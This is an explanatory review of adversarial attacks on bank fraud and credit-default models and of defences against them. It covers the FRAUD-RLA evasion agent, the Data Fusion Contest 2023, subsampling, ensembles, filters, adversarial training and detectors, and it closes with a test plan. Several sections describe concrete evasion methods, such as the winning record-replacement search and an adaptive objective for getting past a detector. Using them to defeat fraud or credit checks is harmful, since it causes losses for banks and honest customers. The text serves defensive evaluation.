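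A card thief may lose the card after a refused payment, so *FRAUD-RLA* measures the average success rate from the first attempt onwards. Its agent starts with no data and receives a reward of 1 if a payment goes through and 0 if not. The comparison method, mimicry, copies the statistical pattern of a sample of genuine payments.

The researchers tested random forests and neural networks on simulated payments and on the same public card data as *Foe for Fraud*. They balanced the two classes and added a rule that rejects payments with extreme values. In the table, "history hidden" means the attacker neither knows nor controls the features that summarise past activity on the card and at the merchant's terminal. For the anonymised public data, the researchers chose at random which features to fix or hide.

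| Data and attacker | Detector | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, controls everything | Random forest | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Simulated, controls everything | Neural network | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Simulated, history hidden | Random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Simulated, history hidden | Neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
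| Public, 25% fixed and 50% hidden | Random forest | 46% | 57% | 64% | 34% |
| Public, 25% fixed and 50% hidden | Neural network | 88% | 94% | 96% | 26% |

On the simulated data, both detectors missed just under a fifth of ordinary frauds. With the history hidden, the agent raised the miss rate to 28% against the random forest and 97% against the neural network, so detectors that perform equally well on ordinary frauds can differ greatly under attack. During the first 300 attempts with the history hidden, the neural network blocked about 60 payments and the random forest about 228. A thief with a few dozen stolen cards would therefore run out long before the agent had learned much from the random forest.

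## What happened when attackers and defenders competed on credit-default models

Most of the models in the last section had no protection against the attacks they faced. The Data Fusion Contest 2023 offered prize money both for attacking credit-default models and for protecting them. Zaytsev and colleagues described and analysed the contest that year, and revised their paper in September 2024. All the contest's evidence concerns whole transaction histories and credit default, with a later check on churn, and none of it concerns fraud.

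### The rules

The data are a year of anonymised bank transactions. Customers count as defaulters if a payment is 90 days or more overdue, and 4% of customers do. Each record has a merchant category code (one of about 1,000), an amount, a currency and a time, and the models score a customer's last 300 records. The organisers trained a GRU on 50,000 customers and gave it to participants, along with 7,080 labelled histories.

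Attackers received the unlabelled histories of another 4,200 customers and returned an altered copy. According to the organisers' page, *Contest legeng*, they could change the MCC and amount of up to ten records per customer, and each amount had to stay within the range for its MCC. They could not add or delete records or change times or currencies.

These are replacement attacks, which an ordinary borrower could not make. The contest fits someone who has gained access to the bank's stored data.

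An attack's score was the fall in ROC AUC it caused. A defence's score was the harmonic mean of the model's ROC AUC on clean and attacked histories:

score = 2 / (1/A_clean + 1/A_attacked)

A model that falls from 0.72 to 0.60 scores 0.655, slightly less than one that stays at 0.66. Defenders therefore gained from better predictions as well as from robustness.

The attack track had 58 participants, who submitted 649 solutions, and the defence track had 42. Attackers first worked against the organisers' model, and defenders against the organisers' attack. The ten best teams from each track then entered two solutions each in a tournament, which gave 400 pairings. Attackers had 24 hours to alter the histories of about 3,500 new customers and could neither see nor query the rival models, so these were transfer attacks. Five of the ten teams in the final attack ranking also appear in the final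 defence ranking, so they had experience building good defences.

### The winning search

The best attack is a variation on Sampling Fool that alters one record at a time:

1. Generate 10,000 candidates, each with one altered record.
2. Score every candidate with a substitute model.
3. Keep the best 100.
4. Generate the next 10,000 from those 100, each with one more altered record, and repeat until ten records have changed.

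The attack's ability to fool unknown models depends on the substitute models used in the search. Half the time, the search used the known GRU. Otherwise it used an ensemble of 100 boosted-tree models, each trained on a different selection of totals and averages calculated from the MCCs and amounts. Each of these models predicted default much less accurately than the GRU, but Zaytsev and colleagues found that this did not weaken the attack. A change that fools many different models probably has a better chance of fooling an unknown one.

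At these settings, the search scores 100,000 candidates per customer, or about 350 million for a tournament file. Finishing in 24 hours means scoring about 4,000 candidates per second, which is manageable for small models.

### A ROC AUC below 0.5

The known GRU started with a ROC AUC of about 0.69, and the best attack lowered it to about 0.25. The organisers' baseline attack, which copied records from other customers, left it at about 0.69.

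ROC AUC compares every defaulter with every customer who repaid, and gives the share of pairs in which the defaulter has the higher default score. Four invented customers make four such pairs:

| Customer | Outcome | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Default | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| B | Default | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| C | Repaid | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| D | Repaid | 0.20 | 0.32 |

Before the attack, the model ranks three of the four pairs correctly, with only B and C the wrong way round, so the ROC AUC is 0.75. After the attack, only B and D are in the right order, and the AUC is 0.25. This is worse than the 0.5 expected from random scores, and a bank that lends to the customers with the lowest scores would favour the defaulters.

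Reversing the GRU's ranking would give a score of 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. The best attack pushed the score lower than that, so the attacker could probably predict defaults better than the GRU. The contest's boosted-tree models scored 0.72 to 0.75 on clean data. An attacker who ranked customers with one of those models and forced the GRU to reverse that ranking would lower the GRU's score to between 0.25 and 0.28.

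The fall to 0.25 also required the attacker to alter everyone's history, raising the scores of good customers as well as lowering those of bad ones. If a random tenth of the defaulters attacked and all ended up with the lowest scores, the ROC AUC would fall only from 0.69 to 0.62. The ROC AUC also doesn't depend on the bank's threshold, so an attack that lowered every score by the same amount would leave the ROC AUC unchanged, even if the bank then granted every loan.

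### How much the hidden models lost

Hidden models lost far less, about 0.05 on average according to Zaytsev and colleagues, but this figure seems to describe the stronger attacks. In the final ranking on *Contest legeng*, the best attack caused an average loss of 0.057 and the tenth best 0.017, and the mean of the top ten is 0.033. The ranking counts only the better of each team's two solutions, so the average over all the attacks can't be higher than 0.033.

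The best attack still lowered ROC AUC by 0.057. For a model with a ROC AUC of 0.70, which is 0.20 better than chance, that loss removes more than a quarter of the advantage. This is hard to reconcile with the statement in the 2023 version of the paper that better defences had made attacks "almost useless" by the second tournament.

A bank runs one model, so average results across many models may be a poor guide to its own risk. Some attacks did well against a few models but badly overall. At a default rate of 4%, each tournament file would contain only about 140 defaulters, too few to separate teams with similar scores.

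### Six defended models

After the contest, Zaytsev and colleagues rebuilt leading solutions and ran a range of attacks against six models:

- The plain GRU has no defence.
- The subsampled GRU uses the same network. It draws a random 90% of the records, shuffles them and scores the result, then repeats this about ten times and averages the scores.
- The boosted trees use 400 features, mostly totals and averages for single MCCs. They learned to reproduce the subsampled GRU's scores, a method called distillation.
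- The two-model mix averages those boosted trees with a second boosted model that uses the same kind of features.
- The five-model mix adds three boosted models that use only features the attacker can't change.
- The filtered mix first removes records that a separate classifier considers suspicious.

The table gives the ROC AUC on the credit-default data. Each attack could change ten records. In the last column, the substitute is the attack winner's boosted ensemble.

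| Target model | No attack | Random changes | Gradient on plain GRU | Search on plain GRU | Search on boosted trees | Search on winner's ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRU | 0.704 | 0.701 | 0.334 | 0.396 | 0.692 | 0.688 |
| Subsampled GRU | 0.713 | 0.719 | 0.713 | 0.705 | 0.711 | 0.713 |
| Boosted trees | 0.742 | 0.727 | 0.741 | 0.719 | 0.378 | 0.604 |
| Two-model mix | 0.743 | 0.738 | 0.746 | 0.741 | 0.425 | 0.701 |
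| Five-model mix | 0.752 | 0.746 | 0.754 | 0.747 | 0.535 | 0.725 |
| Filtered mix | 0.753 | 0.746 | 0.752 | 0.756 | 0.716 | 0.751 |

The plain GRU falls to 0.334 when the attacker uses its gradients, but only to 0.692 when the attacker develops the attack on boosted trees. The boosted trees fall to 0.378 when the attacker searches on them directly, but an attack developed on the GRU lowers their performance little more than random changes do. The trees were trained on the GRU's scores but did not acquire its weaknesses, so two models can give ordinary customers similar scores and still respond quite differently to an attack.

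Zaytsev and colleagues conclude that boosted trees are more robust, and the table supports this when the attacker has access only to a neural network. If the attacker has access to the trees themselves, the trees' performance drops about as much as the GRU's. *FraudBench* found a similar weakness in models that use tables of features. In a single run, the query attack HopSkipJump lowered XGBoost's PR-AUC on loan default to 0.185, slightly worse than a random ranking.

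Raising the limit on changes from three to ten makes an attack much stronger when the substitute model resembles the target. It makes little difference when the two models have different architectures, and the attack then does about as much damage as random changes. The 2021 transfer results were more mixed, with some attacks doing as well or better against a different architecture.

### Why subsampling seemed to work

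The subsampled GRU has the same weights as the plain GRU, but the search that lowers the plain GRU to 0.396 leaves the subsampled one at 0.705. Dropping altered records can't explain the difference, because a random 90% sample keeps nine of the ten on average and all ten about 35% of the time.

Shuffling is a more likely explanation. The search chooses each change for a particular place in the history, and a GRU processes records in order, so shuffling the records may break up a combination of changes that worked only in its original order. Order seems to matter little for ordinary predictions, since the subsampled GRU ranks unaltered customers slightly better than the plain GRU does. Testing shuffling and sampling separately would show which one protects the model.

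The defence did less well on churn. The histories there average about 100 records, and the attacker could change five. These are the figures from the 2024 revision:

| Target model | No attack | Search on plain GRU | Search on boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRU | 0.767 | 0.335 | 0.712 |
| Subsampled GRU | 0.764 | 0.593 | 0.718 |
| Boosted trees | 0.823 | 0.764 | 0.338 |
| Boosted mix | 0.800 | 0.794 | 0.715 |
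| Filtered mix | 0.799 | 0.797 | 0.776 |

The subsampled GRU's score fell by 0.171 under an attack that did not account for the subsampling. The churn figures also changed between versions of the paper. In the last column, the figure for the boosted mix is 0.585 in the 2023 version and 0.715 in the revision.

Only one attack in the study targets the subsampled GRU itself. This gradient-based attack lowers the model's ROC AUC on credit default from 0.713 to 0.698. It harms the plain GRU more, lowering its ROC AUC to 0.661. The smaller drop is weak evidence that subsampling works as a defence, because a gradient computed on one random subsample may be useless on the next.

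Research on images offers a warning here. As Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, recount, a defence that randomly resized and padded images came second in a 2017 robustness competition. Its developers had not tested it against attackers with full knowledge of the transformations. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, then attacked it with a gradient averaged over many random draws:

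g = (1/m) · Σ ∇L(f(t_i(x)))

Here t_i is one random transformation, f is the classifier, L is the loss and m is the number of draws. The classifier's accuracy under attack fell from 32.8%, the lowest figure its developers had reported, to 0%.

Sitawarin and colleagues tuned a defence of this kind to be as robust as they could make it. On one image dataset, its accuracy was 71% under the usual averaged-gradient attack but 6% under a stronger attack. On a second dataset, accuracy was 34% under the usual attack and 30% under the stronger one.

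For transaction histories, the attacker could score each candidate by its average over ten shuffled samples. With 1,000 candidates at each of ten steps, this takes 100,000 model runs per customer, no more than the winning attack used. The table includes no such search. It might be less effective than the image attacks, which can alter every pixel slightly, because this attacker can change only ten records. Until someone runs it, the 0.705 is evidence only that the defence stops an attacker who doesn't know about it.

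### Ensembles that share a model with the attacker

The search on boosted trees is also a partial white-box attack on the two mixes, because both contain the model that the attacker used. That model has half the weight in the two-model mix and an eighth in the five-model mix. In the five-model mix, a second boosted model with similar features has another eighth, and three models that the attacker can't affect have the remaining three quarters. Even so, the five-model mix's score falls from 0.752 to 0.535.

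The low default rate may explain why. If most customers have low default scores, the three unaffected models differ only slightly from one customer to the next. A large change in the other two can then outweigh them. Take two invented customers:

| | Three unaffected models | Two attacked models | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulter | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.065 |
| Customer who repays | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.173 |

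The unaffected models rank the two customers correctly, but the ensemble does not. Averaging customers' ranks instead of their raw scores would limit how much one model can change the result.

The contest rules let attackers change only MCCs and amounts, which leaves each record's time and currency as protected features. A boosted model that used only protected features had a ROC AUC of 0.688 on one half of the data and 0.631 on the other, compared with 0.742 and 0.728 for the ordinary boosted trees. But a borrower who adds purchases controls their timing, so such a model would not be immune to an append attack. A bank would have to draw up its own list of protected features for the attacker it wants to defend against.

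The winner's ensemble is a fairer test of the mixes because none of them includes it. When the attack uses that ensemble, the single boosted model loses 0.138, the two-model mix 0.042 and the five-model mix 0.027. Combining models seems to help against an attacker whose model is not in the mix, even one who also uses boosted trees.

Two further attacks searched using both the GRU and a boosted model, and their published results for the two-model mix look swapped. When the search included the boosted trees, the five-model mix's score fell to 0.537 but the two-model mix's only to 0.725, although the trees have four times as much weight in the two-model mix. When the search included the winner's ensemble, the scores were 0.736 and 0.428, respectively. Exchanging 0.725 and 0.428 would make both attacks consistent with the rest of the table, so both numbers are worth checking before citing.

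### The filter and the attacks it had seen

The filter helps more than combining models does against the search on boosted trees. The single boosted model scores 0.378, the five-model mix 0.535 and the filtered mix 0.716. The filtered mix's lowest score under any attack in the study is 0.715. The filter barely changes the score on clean histories, where the two mixes are within 0.003 of each other.

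The filter is a boosted-tree classifier that estimates, one transaction at a time, whether an attacker has altered the record, so it can't detect that a transaction is out of character for the customer. It probably relies on unusual combinations within the record, such as an amount that is allowed for its MCC but very rare in practice. The contest's rule on amounts excludes only values outside the allowed range, so a search can produce many such records.

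Zaytsev and colleagues trained the filter on examples from some of their attacks but didn't state which. The results may therefore include attacks that were used to train the filter. Retraining on attacked examples has the same problem. None of the attacks was designed to avoid the filter, either. An attacker who knew about it could train a similar one and discard every candidate it flagged. Even if it flagged 95% of 10,000 candidates, 500 would remain at each step. Those might do less damage, but the published results don't show how much less.

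### Is concealment the best defence?

Zaytsev and colleagues find that models are vulnerable even when the attacker can't see them and changes only about 3% of the records, but they also call concealing the model the most effective defence. The results are compatible with both conclusions, since the best attack on the known GRU lowered its score by more than 0.4, while the best attack on hidden models lowered their scores by an average of 0.057.

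However, the contest tested a very strict form of concealment, in which attackers saw neither the scores nor the decisions of the models they targeted. Athalye and colleagues argue that a credible test should at least tell attackers the model's architecture and training method and let them query it. In practice, a loan applicant learns the bank's decision and may be able to apply again. In Carminati and colleagues' study of bank transfers, which used tables of features, attackers who knew little about the detector did almost as well as those who knew much more.

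In other ways, the contest's hidden models were easier to attack than a bank's would be. Attackers and defenders had the same labelled customer data, and the defenders started from a network that every attacker also had. An outsider without that data or network might do less damage. The average loss is therefore an uncertain guide to what a bank should expect.

Concealing the model also protects it only until it leaks. Judging by scores on the attack track, participants needed about two weeks to break the GRU completely once they had it. Zaytsev and colleagues therefore advise banks to act quickly after a leak.

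The paper's own figures also give reason to question the claim that concealment works best. The single boosted model fell to 0.604 even though the attacker had only a separate ensemble. The filtered mix stayed at 0.716 or above against the same attacks, including one by an attacker who held part of the mix. In this comparison the filter helped more than concealment did, but the attackers did not know about the filter.

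## Choosing a defence and testing it

Many published defences, like the filter in the credit-default contest, have been tested only against attackers who didn't know about them. Fursov and colleagues tested two defences on whole transaction histories: retraining the model on attacked examples, and adding a second model to detect attacks.

### Retraining on attacked histories

Adversarial training in its simplest form has four steps:

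1. Train the model on ordinary histories.
2. Run an attack on labelled histories to produce altered copies.
3. Give each copy the correct label of the history it came from.
4. Add the copies to the training data and train the model further.

A more expensive version creates new attacks at every training step and minimises a weighted loss:

L = α · loss(x, y) + (1 − α) · loss(x′, y)

Here x is the original history, x′ the attacked one, y the correct label and α the weight on ordinary data. Suppose the invented borrower would default. The original score of 0.40 gives a loss of 0.92, and the attacked score of 0.33 gives 1.11. With α = 0.5 the combined loss is 1.01, and training the model to reduce this loss raises both scores.

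Fursov and colleagues used the simpler version on GRUs that predict age group, and averaged the results over ten runs. On Age 2, about 15,000 attacked histories restored accuracy against most attacks. Sampling Fool, which replaces records with samples from a transaction language model, still worked, though less well than before. By the study's count, the target model's training data for Age 2 covered about 4,500 customers, so 15,000 is more than three attacked histories per customer.

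The undefended model was right 66% of the time, so an adversarial accuracy of 0.66 is a full recovery if it means the share of predictions that are correct. If it means the share that are unchanged, the attack still changes about a third of them.

The researchers hardened each model against one attack, so the result doesn't show that training against one attack protects against another. Gradient attacks are probably the easiest to train against, because they keep inserting the same few codes and a model can learn to ignore them. Sampling Fool draws on most of the vocabulary, so there is no small set of codes for a model to ignore.

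### A separate detector

The other defence does not change the scoring model. Fursov and colleagues trained a second GRU to tell original histories from attacked ones, so that a bank could set suspicious histories aside. Training it for more than ten passes through the data did not improve it. Half the histories in the test were attacked, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

| Attack | Age 1 | Age 2 | Churn | Credit default |
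|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concat FGSM (appends) | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| Concat Sampling Fool (appends) | 0.998 | 0.986 | 0.967 | 0.988 |
| FGSM (replaces) | 0.493 | 0.946 | 0.800 | 0.953 |
| Sampling Fool (replaces) | 0.500 | 0.623 | 0.661 | 0.422 |

The detector recognised nearly all the append attacks but did little better than guessing on Sampling Fool, and worse than guessing on credit default. Sampling Fool rewrites past records, which most customers can't do, so it is a concern for a lender mainly when someone has access to the bank's stored data. The test doesn't cover mule accounts, which may not consist of an original history with a few foreign records added.

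The near-perfect results on append attacks need a further check. Concat Sampling Fool adds fairly ordinary purchases, yet the detector almost never missed them. It may have learned to recognise how the program adds records, such as by an unusual length or a mismatch between the last dates and amounts, rather than the attack itself. A tester can check this by appending records that were not chosen as an attack, such as the customer's own next purchases or random draws from the language model. If the detector flags those too, it has learned to spot additions, and it may miss a customer who carries out the attack by making real purchases.

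### What the detector would do at a bank

Attacked histories are rare in real data. Suppose a bank checks 1,000,000 histories, 100 of which have been attacked. A detector with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity catches 99 of the attacked histories but also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 honest ones. That makes 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real.

| Specificity | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
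|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 99.9% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 99.99% | 99 | 100 | 50% |

Even with a result of 1.000 for Concat FGSM on credit default, the false-positive rate could be as high as 0.1%, because the result is rounded to three decimal places. In this example, that would mean false alarms for about 1,000 honest customers.

The bank can increase the share of alarms that are real by running the detector only when it matters, such as when a customer applies for a loan. If 20,000 of the million customers apply and all 100 attackers are among them, the same 99% detector raises 199 false alarms, and about a third of its alarms are real.

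Some research on detectors reports sensitivity at a false-positive rate too high for any bank to use. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for attacks on text classifiers that needs no attacked examples for training. It caught between 96% and 100% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 10%, which would mean nearly 100,000 false alarms among the million histories.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

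A defence changes what an attacker has to do, so testing it against old attacks gives little evidence of how long it will last. Attackers may also learn about a bank's detector from former staff, suppliers or repeated applications.

RTD-Guard shows how a detector can work in tests and still leave a gap. It uses a language model trained to spot words that something has replaced, and works in four steps:

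1. Estimate the probability that each token is a replacement.
2. Mask the five most suspicious tokens.
3. Run the classifier with and without the mask.
4. Raise an alarm if the squared change in the classifier's confidence is above 0.09, which is a change of 0.30.

This suits attacks on text classifiers, which often change the confidence by a large amount. The invented borrower needed only a small change. Masking the added cash withdrawal would return the default score from 0.33 to 0.40, a squared change of 0.0049, so the detector would not raise an alarm even if it found the right record. A much lower alarm threshold would catch the borrower, but would probably also flag many honest customers whose scores depend on a few records. Zhu and colleagues tested four existing attacks, none of which tried to avoid the detector.

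An attacker who knows about a detector has two conditions to meet. The new history must change the decision and must not raise an alarm. Suppose the borrower's bank blocks any application with a detector score above 0.90:

| Added purchase | Default score | Detector score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery store | 0.40 | 0.05 | Refused |
| Cash machine | 0.33 | 0.96 | Blocked |
| Bookshop | 0.34 | 0.20 | Granted |

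An attack that considers only the default score picks the cash machine, and the test then reports perfect detection. An adaptive attack minimises a combined objective such as

J = default score + λ · max(0, detector score − 0.90)

With λ = 10, the cash machine scores 0.93 and the bookshop 0.34, so the attack picks the bookshop. The test should use both the bank's actual detector and a substitute that the attacker trains on other data. The tester may then retrain the detector on the histories that got through, but must attack it again after retraining. The tester should report the success rate after the last attack, not the rate after the last round of retraining.

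After adversarial training, the tester freezes the model's new weights and generates attacks from scratch, because replaying the old attacked histories shows only whether the model has learned those examples. The new tests should include attacks that the training left out, more added records, and a substitute model that has had the same adversarial training. Comparing the codes that the attack uses before and after retraining would show whether it has merely switched to different ones.

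An attack can also fail because of its own flaws rather than the strength of the defence. Letting a sound attack add more records, try more candidates or have full access to the model shouldn't lower its success rate. Trying every possible single added record is a further check.

Nobody appears to have published such a test of a defended transaction-sequence model in 2025 or 2026. The recent evidence on fraud comes from tabular data, and the tests were only partial. The agent in *FRAUD-RLA* learned from the decisions of a classifier combined with a rule against extreme values, so it adapted to a simple defence, but the defence never changed in response. *FraudBench* tested its hardened network with the same kind and strength of attack used in training.

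### When a missed fraud becomes training data

A fraud that gets past the model may stay in the bank's records as an honest payment. Biarese points out in *AdvBench* that if the bank retrains regularly on such records, a successful evasion is also a poisoning attack.

Paladini, Monti and colleagues, in *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), simulated this with bank transfers, again using tables of features. An attacker made transfers from the accounts of 30 victims over two months, while the bank retrained its detector every one or two weeks. Undetected transfers entered the training data as legitimate, and the attacker then tried larger and more frequent ones. An attacker with no knowledge of the detector stole about €42,000 to €350,000, depending on the model and on how greedy the attacker was.

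These losses don't show how much of the damage came from poisoning. The attacker planned to increase the amounts anyway, and the simulation doesn't include a detector that stopped learning for comparison. Missed frauds can also help the attacker without any retraining. The detectors use features such as the number of earlier payments to the same recipient, so a successful fraud makes the next one look more familiar.

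The defence in the study is a form of adversarial training designed for this kind of attacker. The program takes random genuine transfers and replaces details such as the recipient and the internet connection, but not the amount or time. It selects the altered transfers that the current detector classifies as legitimate, labels them as fraud and retrains the detector. The table shows the average amount stolen with the defence in place, and the change compared with no defence.

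| Detector | Attacker knows nothing about the model | Attacker knows everything |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | €1,330 (−99%) | €102,420 (−76%) |
| Random forest | €3,836 (−93%) | €89,213 (−70%) |
| Support vector machine | €24,991 (−91%) | €246,774 (−73%) |
| Logistic regression | €62,960 (−75%) | €294,690 (−56%) |
| Neural network | €113,868 (−57%) | €326,453 (−35%) |
| Active learning | €49,463 (−6%) | €206,770 (−24%) |

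As in Carminati and colleagues' study, the bank never catches an attacker who has an exact copy of the detector. The defence still helps, because fewer and smaller transfers pass the attacker's own check. This is the closest Paladini and colleagues come to an adaptive test, but the attacker, who knows the defence, still uses the same search as before. They leave attacks designed to beat the defence for future work.

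General-purpose defences did poorly in the same simulation. Training the neural network on FGSM examples raised the average loss by 13% when the attacker knew nothing, but lowered it by 4% to 6% when the attacker knew more. Anomaly detectors didn't help consistently, because these frauds imitate the victim's normal behaviour. Adversarial training seems to work here when the training examples resemble what the attacker will do.

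The study also measured how the defence affected honest customers, which studies rarely do. False positives rose by 13% to 83%, depending on the model. A detector that wrongly flags 50,000 of a million honest transfers would flag about 57,000 to 91,000 with the defence.

Research on malware suggests that altered examples need correct labels when they are used for training. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), a classifier missed 26% of the altered malicious files. Adding such files to the training data lowered the miss rate when they were labelled correctly, but could badly damage the classifier when they were mislabelled.

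One remedy is to have people check some examples before retraining. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) describes a system that picks the files least like its training data, lets analysts inspect and correct them, and adds them to the next training set. A bank that chose payments for review this way would probably miss frauds that imitate ordinary spending, for the same reason that the anomaly detectors failed. A random sample of accepted payments would at least include some of these frauds.

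Some newer models can be poisoned without retraining. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests models that read a set of labelled examples along with the record they classify. The attack plants examples that link a chosen pattern to a chosen label. If a bank filled the example set with recent payments, a fraud it missed could affect decisions immediately.

Credit models differ from fraud models because repayment eventually shows whether a borrower defaulted. If a borrower gets a loan through an attack and then defaults, the lender has a correctly labelled attacked example, which adversarial training needs. The label comes late, since a borrower in the contest data counted as defaulting only after being 90 days overdue. Refused applicants have no repayment outcome.

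### Delays, limits and human review

A bank could also ignore the most recent records, as Breckenridge and colleagues suggested for πCreds. This would slow an attack but not prevent it, and it can't work for card fraud, where the bank has to judge the newest payment.

Ignoring recent records harms honest customers with short histories or recent changes in their lives. If the invented borrower applies on 11 March and the bank ignores the last seven days, only two of the five records remain. A customer who has just found a job would have to wait for the new salary to count, and the bank would be slower to notice when a customer has lost a job. No published study seems to have measured this effect on credit decisions. The nearest evidence is Revolut's test of late data, in which deleting recent events barely affected fraud detection overall. A lender could measure the effect on past applications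 by removing the last 7, 30 or 90 days of records and counting how many good borrowers it would have refused.

Limiting repeated scoring helps only against attackers who need to learn from the target. The results of *FRAUD-RLA* on simulated payments, with every feature under the attacker's control, show how much that varies. These are success rates for separate blocks of attempts, calculated from the published averages:

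| Detector | Attempts 1–300 | Attempts 301–1,000 | Attempts 1,001–4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 15% | 46% | 88% |
| Neural network | 72% | 92% | 90% |

Stopping the attacker after 300 attempts would help a lot with the random forest but only a little with the neural network. A limit on each card would do little, because the experiment treats each attempt as a new transaction with its own card and history. The bank would have to link attempts in some other way, such as by device. Limiting attempts doesn't affect a transfer attack.

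A limit on repeated attempts would sometimes block honest customers who retry a failed payment or reapply for a loan after their finances improve. *FRAUD-RLA* doesn't measure how often this would happen. A bank could estimate it from its logs by counting the genuine retries and successful second applications that each limit would have blocked.

Human review often provides limited protection because the model doesn't flag a successful attack, so investigators rarely see it. For a loan, the bank would need to review applications that the model only narrowly approves. If the borrower's bank grants loans automatically only below 0.30 and sends scores from 0.30 to 0.35 to an analyst, the analyst will review the borrower's application at its attacked score of 0.33. To avoid review, the borrower must lower the log-odds by 0.44 instead of 0.21, which takes two added records instead of one at 0.30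 per record.

If 5% of 100,000 honest applicants fall in that band, 5,000 people wait for a loan that the model would have granted at once. Nobody seems to have measured this delay or how often analysts recognise an attacked history. The recognition rate matters more, because an analyst who sees only ordinary purchases may approve the loan.

### A test plan

The order below puts cheap tests first, and each result limits what the tester can claim.

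1. **Describe the attacker and run controls.** Fix the editable fields, the budget and the access to the model. Then append random purchases and copies of the customer's own purchases. If these change nearly as many decisions as an attack does, the model is unstable in general, and the bank should fix that before it buys a defence.

2. **Attack the undefended model with full access.** Try every permitted single record on a sample of customers, then search for longer additions. If no single record changes a customer's decision, that customer is safe from one-record attacks within those rules, on that version of the model. This doesn't cover two records.

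3. **Attack through several substitutes.** Vary the architecture and the training data. A low success rate supports a claim about attackers with similar resources, but it doesn't justify relying on secrecy.

4. **Measure the defence on honest customers.** Use realistic base rates and count false alarms, delays and loans wrongly refused. If the bank couldn't handle the alarms, it should reject the defence at this point, however well it detects attacks.

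5. **Run attacks that the defence has not seen.** If it stops only the attacks used to train it, the tester can claim protection against those attacks by name. Success against new ones justifies going on to the adaptive test.

6. **Attack the defence with full knowledge of it.** Increase the search effort until the success rate levels off. If it levels off at a low value, the bank has reason to rely on the defence against the attacker described in step 1. If it keeps rising, the defence only makes attacks more expensive. Even no successes in 1,000 independent attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 0.3%.

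7. **Replay several months of retraining.** Run three copies of the model on the same data. Retrain one with missed attacks under the labels the bank would give them, retrain another with the correct labels, and leave the third unchanged. If attacks succeed more often against the first copy than against the second, the bank needs better label checks before it automates retraining.

8. **Run the defence alongside live decisions without letting it act.** Compare its alarms with later outcomes and with a random sample of unflagged cases. Acceptable costs would justify a limited launch. After any change to the model, the detector or the data fields, steps 2 to 6 need repeating.
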